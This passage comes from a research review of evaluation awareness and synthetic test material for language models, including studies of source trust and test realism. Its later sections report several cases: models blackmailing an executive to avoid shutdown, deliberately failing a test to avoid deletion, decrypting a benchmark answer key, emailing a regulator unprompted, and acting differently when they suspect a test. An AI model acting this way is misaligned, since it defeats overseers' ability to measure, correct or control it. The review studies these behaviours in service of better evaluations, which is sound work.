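Models may still notice that something is invented. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B whether 24 made-up entities, such as the mineral orrenite and the Ondari River, were real or fictional. It gave "real" an average probability of 0.8% for these, compared with 94.6% for matching real entities such as olivine and the Irrawaddy River. However, many of the invented names sound like fantasy fiction, and the question raised the possibility that they were fictional. A model may be much less likely to suspect an invented person with an ordinary name, such as David Hale, when it isn't asked.

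Training on invented documents made models worse at recognizing made-up entities. In models trained on 10,000 documents about one false fact, the average probability assigned to "real" for these entities rose to 34.3%. Researchers who insert invented facts through training should therefore check whether the model has also become more likely to accept other invented things as real.

### Sources that deserve distrust

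In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models consider where a statement comes from. They had GPT-4o write about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and unsigned conspiracy texts. Each document carried a web address or other source label. In the prompt, they told the tested models to ignore untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had nothing reliable.

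In one task, the only relevant document was unreliable, so the model should have declined to answer. In another, a reliable document gave a slightly different figure, such as an agency budget of $11 billion instead of $9.5 billion. These are the percentages of wrong responses:

| Unreliable source | GPT-4o, alone | Gemini 2.5 Pro, alone | o3, alone | GPT-4o, against Britannica | Gemini, against Britannica | o3, against Britannica |
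|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4chan, an anonymous forum | 99.5 | 37.3 | 99.2 | 10.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| Fan fiction | 99.8 | 71.3 | 99.8 | 24.3 | 6.7 | 2.8 |
| Unsigned text | 99.3 | 46.7 | 100.0 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 |

The models usually chose Britannica, so they could evidently tell the sources apart. But when they had no other source, GPT-4o and o3 almost always repeated the unreliable figure. Summaries had a similar weakness. For one, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is not a factual source, then named a grant programme that appeared only in the fan fiction.

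Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated the contradiction task with 413 pairs of real news articles, into which a language model had inserted conflicting details such as the colour of someone's shirt. GPT-4o's error rate was 28.8%, compared with an average of 20.3% on the synthetic documents, and Gemini's was 24.0%, compared with 9.3%. They suggest that the error rates were higher because real news articles resemble each other more than a newspaper report resembles a forum post. Gemini answered "I don't know" to 22% of the questions about the real articles, so nearly all of its errors were failures to choose a source.

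These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more careful. If they are not, distrust of sources is unlikely to spoil a plain reading test. The greater risk is that a model may repeat whatever it finds in a company corpus with outdated or unreliable files. Ahdritz and Kleiman also noticed that models occasionally suspected the facts were fictional.

### Suspecting a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters little in a test of whether the model can read an invoice correctly, but a great deal in a test of whether it would alter one.

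*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), distinguishes two causes of a model's awareness that it is being tested. One is the environment, such as a fake-looking search result or a suspiciously convenient tool. The other is the task, such as a request to make another AI system less inclined to preserve itself. A tester can improve the environment, but a high-stakes task may look like a test in any setting. If models received the same tasks in real use, they would presumably be just as suspicious, so the test would still be representative.

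To isolate the effect of the environment, the researchers took records of their own staff's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A language model summarised each task, and the researchers ran the same tasks in their simulated environment. They then showed models pairs of transcripts, one real and one simulated, and asked which came from a test. Most models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, scored 62%. But all the models in this comparison recognised the test more often when the simulated task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research.

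Testers can also count how often a model suggests, without being asked, that it might be in a test. In the sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and the Opus 4.5 preview in 17.1%. The count for GPT-5 was zero, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reports that AISI found Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and mentioned being tested in 11% of interactions. A tester who relied only on what the models wrote would have thought that the newer model recognised tests less often.

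Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a similar gap in six open models. Simple classifiers could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the models' internal states, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a language-model judge detected no sign of awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the ordinary ones from real conversations, so the classifiers may have detected differences in style or topic as well.

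### Making the setting more realistic

Much of the work on realism uses Petri, an automated testing tool from Anthropic. A language model called the auditor writes the user's messages, the files and the tool results during the test, so there is no fixed corpus. Petri's realism filter scores each item the auditor writes and triggers a new version if the score is too low.

In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried two further methods. In *critique refinement*, the auditor writes four versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticises them, the auditor revises each one twice, and the copy picks the most realistic version. The other method runs the tested model inside a real programming assistant, such as Claude Code, so that its instructions and tools are genuine.

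The researchers then showed a copy of the tested model pairs of transcripts, one simulated and one real, and asked which was more realistic. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the copy chose the simulated transcript, so 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

| Model | Ordinary Petri, all tasks | Critique refinement, all tasks | Ordinary Petri, coding | Real programming assistant, coding |
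|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

Both methods helped, but all four models could still usually identify the simulation. On coding tasks, combining the methods gave the best result for every model. Even then, GPT-5.5 mistook the simulation for the real one in only 9% of pairs, compared with 1% or less with the realism filter.

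The researchers also started tests from the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions, so the task was the same in both transcripts. The best single method still got below 20% with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. This is much worse than the near-chance results of Souly and colleagues, perhaps because the models are newer. The two studies also used different simulations and questions, however.

A model can voice less suspicion that it is being tested and still find the material unrealistic. In another version of the experiment, Claude Opus 4.7's average score for voicing suspicion fell from 19% of the maximum to under 1%, but it still judged the simulated transcript less realistic in 89% of pairs.

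Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite an OpenAI method that needs much less invented material. It takes the beginnings of real user conversations, with identifying details removed, and has a new model continue them. The model showed signs of recognizing a test about as often as it did in ordinary use. Few outside testers have such records, and the method can't cover situations that no user has yet created.

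Making a test more realistic can also change what it measures. Under critique refinement, GPT-5.5's tests followed their original instructions less closely, and its score for worrying behaviour fell, while the other three models' scores rose. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier misbehaviour was drastic steps nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, after blunt provocations that the realistic versions left out. The lower score therefore doesn't show how GPT-5.5 would have behaved in the original situation if it had believed the situation was real.

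### Why reading scores may survive suspicion

The correct answer to a reading question does not depend on whether the documents are true. If David's article says he is a farmer, "farmer" is right even if David never existed. In a test of behaviour, however, the model's choice may depend on whether anyone could be hurt or whether someone is checking. Suspicion that the documents are invented could therefore make a model behave better or worse than it would in real use.

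The SynthWorlds results fit this account, since invented names did not lower scores once the models had the needed documents. But the comparison doesn't show whether the models noticed that the names were invented.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that open models can detect test-like settings and that this measurably affects safety. But its measures of detection and of sensitivity to safety framing were only weakly related, so a model that is good at spotting tests does not necessarily change its behaviour much.

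Heidari and colleagues describe the evidence on behaviour as mixed, but they cite two experiments in which thinking about a test changed what models did. Schoen and colleagues found that such thinking reduced covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, refuse more requests. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that models can also mistake real people for simulated ones. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

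Sutradhar and Roger tried to influence such beliefs directly. Their model, which they had trained to accept stated facts, played an email assistant at a fictional company, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive over the affair in 13 of 120 runs. When the prompt also stated that the mailbox was real, it did so in 8 to 20 runs, depending on where the statement appeared, and no placement had a clear effect. The experiment could not show much, because the model had mentioned a test in only 5 of 120 runs without the statement. Before the training, the model had used blackmail in half of its runs, a larger difference than the statement made, so the training may itself have changed the behaviour under test.

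Suspicion can also change an ability score when the model has a reason to fail or a way to cheat. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers to a test, then deliberately submitted a failing score to avoid deletion. Heidari and colleagues cite a report that Claude Opus 4.6, after failing to find answers to two BrowseComp questions by searching, worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answer key. Most questions about an invented family give the model neither a reason to fail nor a way to cheat, provided it has no internet access.

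None of these experiments measured both reading and behaviour on the same documents, so a difference between the two is reasonable to expect but not established.

### Checks a tester can run

A tester can give the model pairs of documents, one synthetic and one real, and ask which is synthetic. The two should match in type and subject, or the model may use those differences to tell them apart. The real documents should be unpublished, because the model might recognise published ones from its training data. With 200 pairs, accuracy between about 43% and 57% is compatible with guessing. A higher score shows that the model can identify synthetic documents when asked, but not that it would consider the possibility unprompted.

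The tester can also read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, using clear rules about what counts. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) separates a hedged "this might be a test" from a confident statement and also covers remarks about a simulated environment. The wording of the rules can greatly change the measured rate. On a cautious scale from 0 to 3, the judge used by Heidari and colleagues found signs of awareness in about 3–6% of outputs from the trained Olmo models. When it rescored the same outputs from 0 to 100, 57–67% scored above zero, most of them near the top of the scale. A tester should therefore read a sample of outputs personally before trusting a rate from a language model.

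Finally, the tester can ask the same questions with and without a sentence stating that the world is fictional. Suppose that, out of 500 questions, a model gets 20 right only with the sentence and 10 right only without it. The sentence then raises the score by 2 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.1, so the test gives no clear evidence that doubts about the documents were lowering the score. If the score rose by 10 points, the tester should keep the sentence in every reading test.

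In the main runs of a behavioural test, the same sentence would reveal that the company is fictional, but it is useful in a separate set of runs. If the model misbehaves much more or less often in those runs, the main result depends on whether the model treated the company as real. If the rates are the same, the company's being real or fictional may not affect the model's behaviour, or the model may have treated the company as probably fictional in the main runs too.
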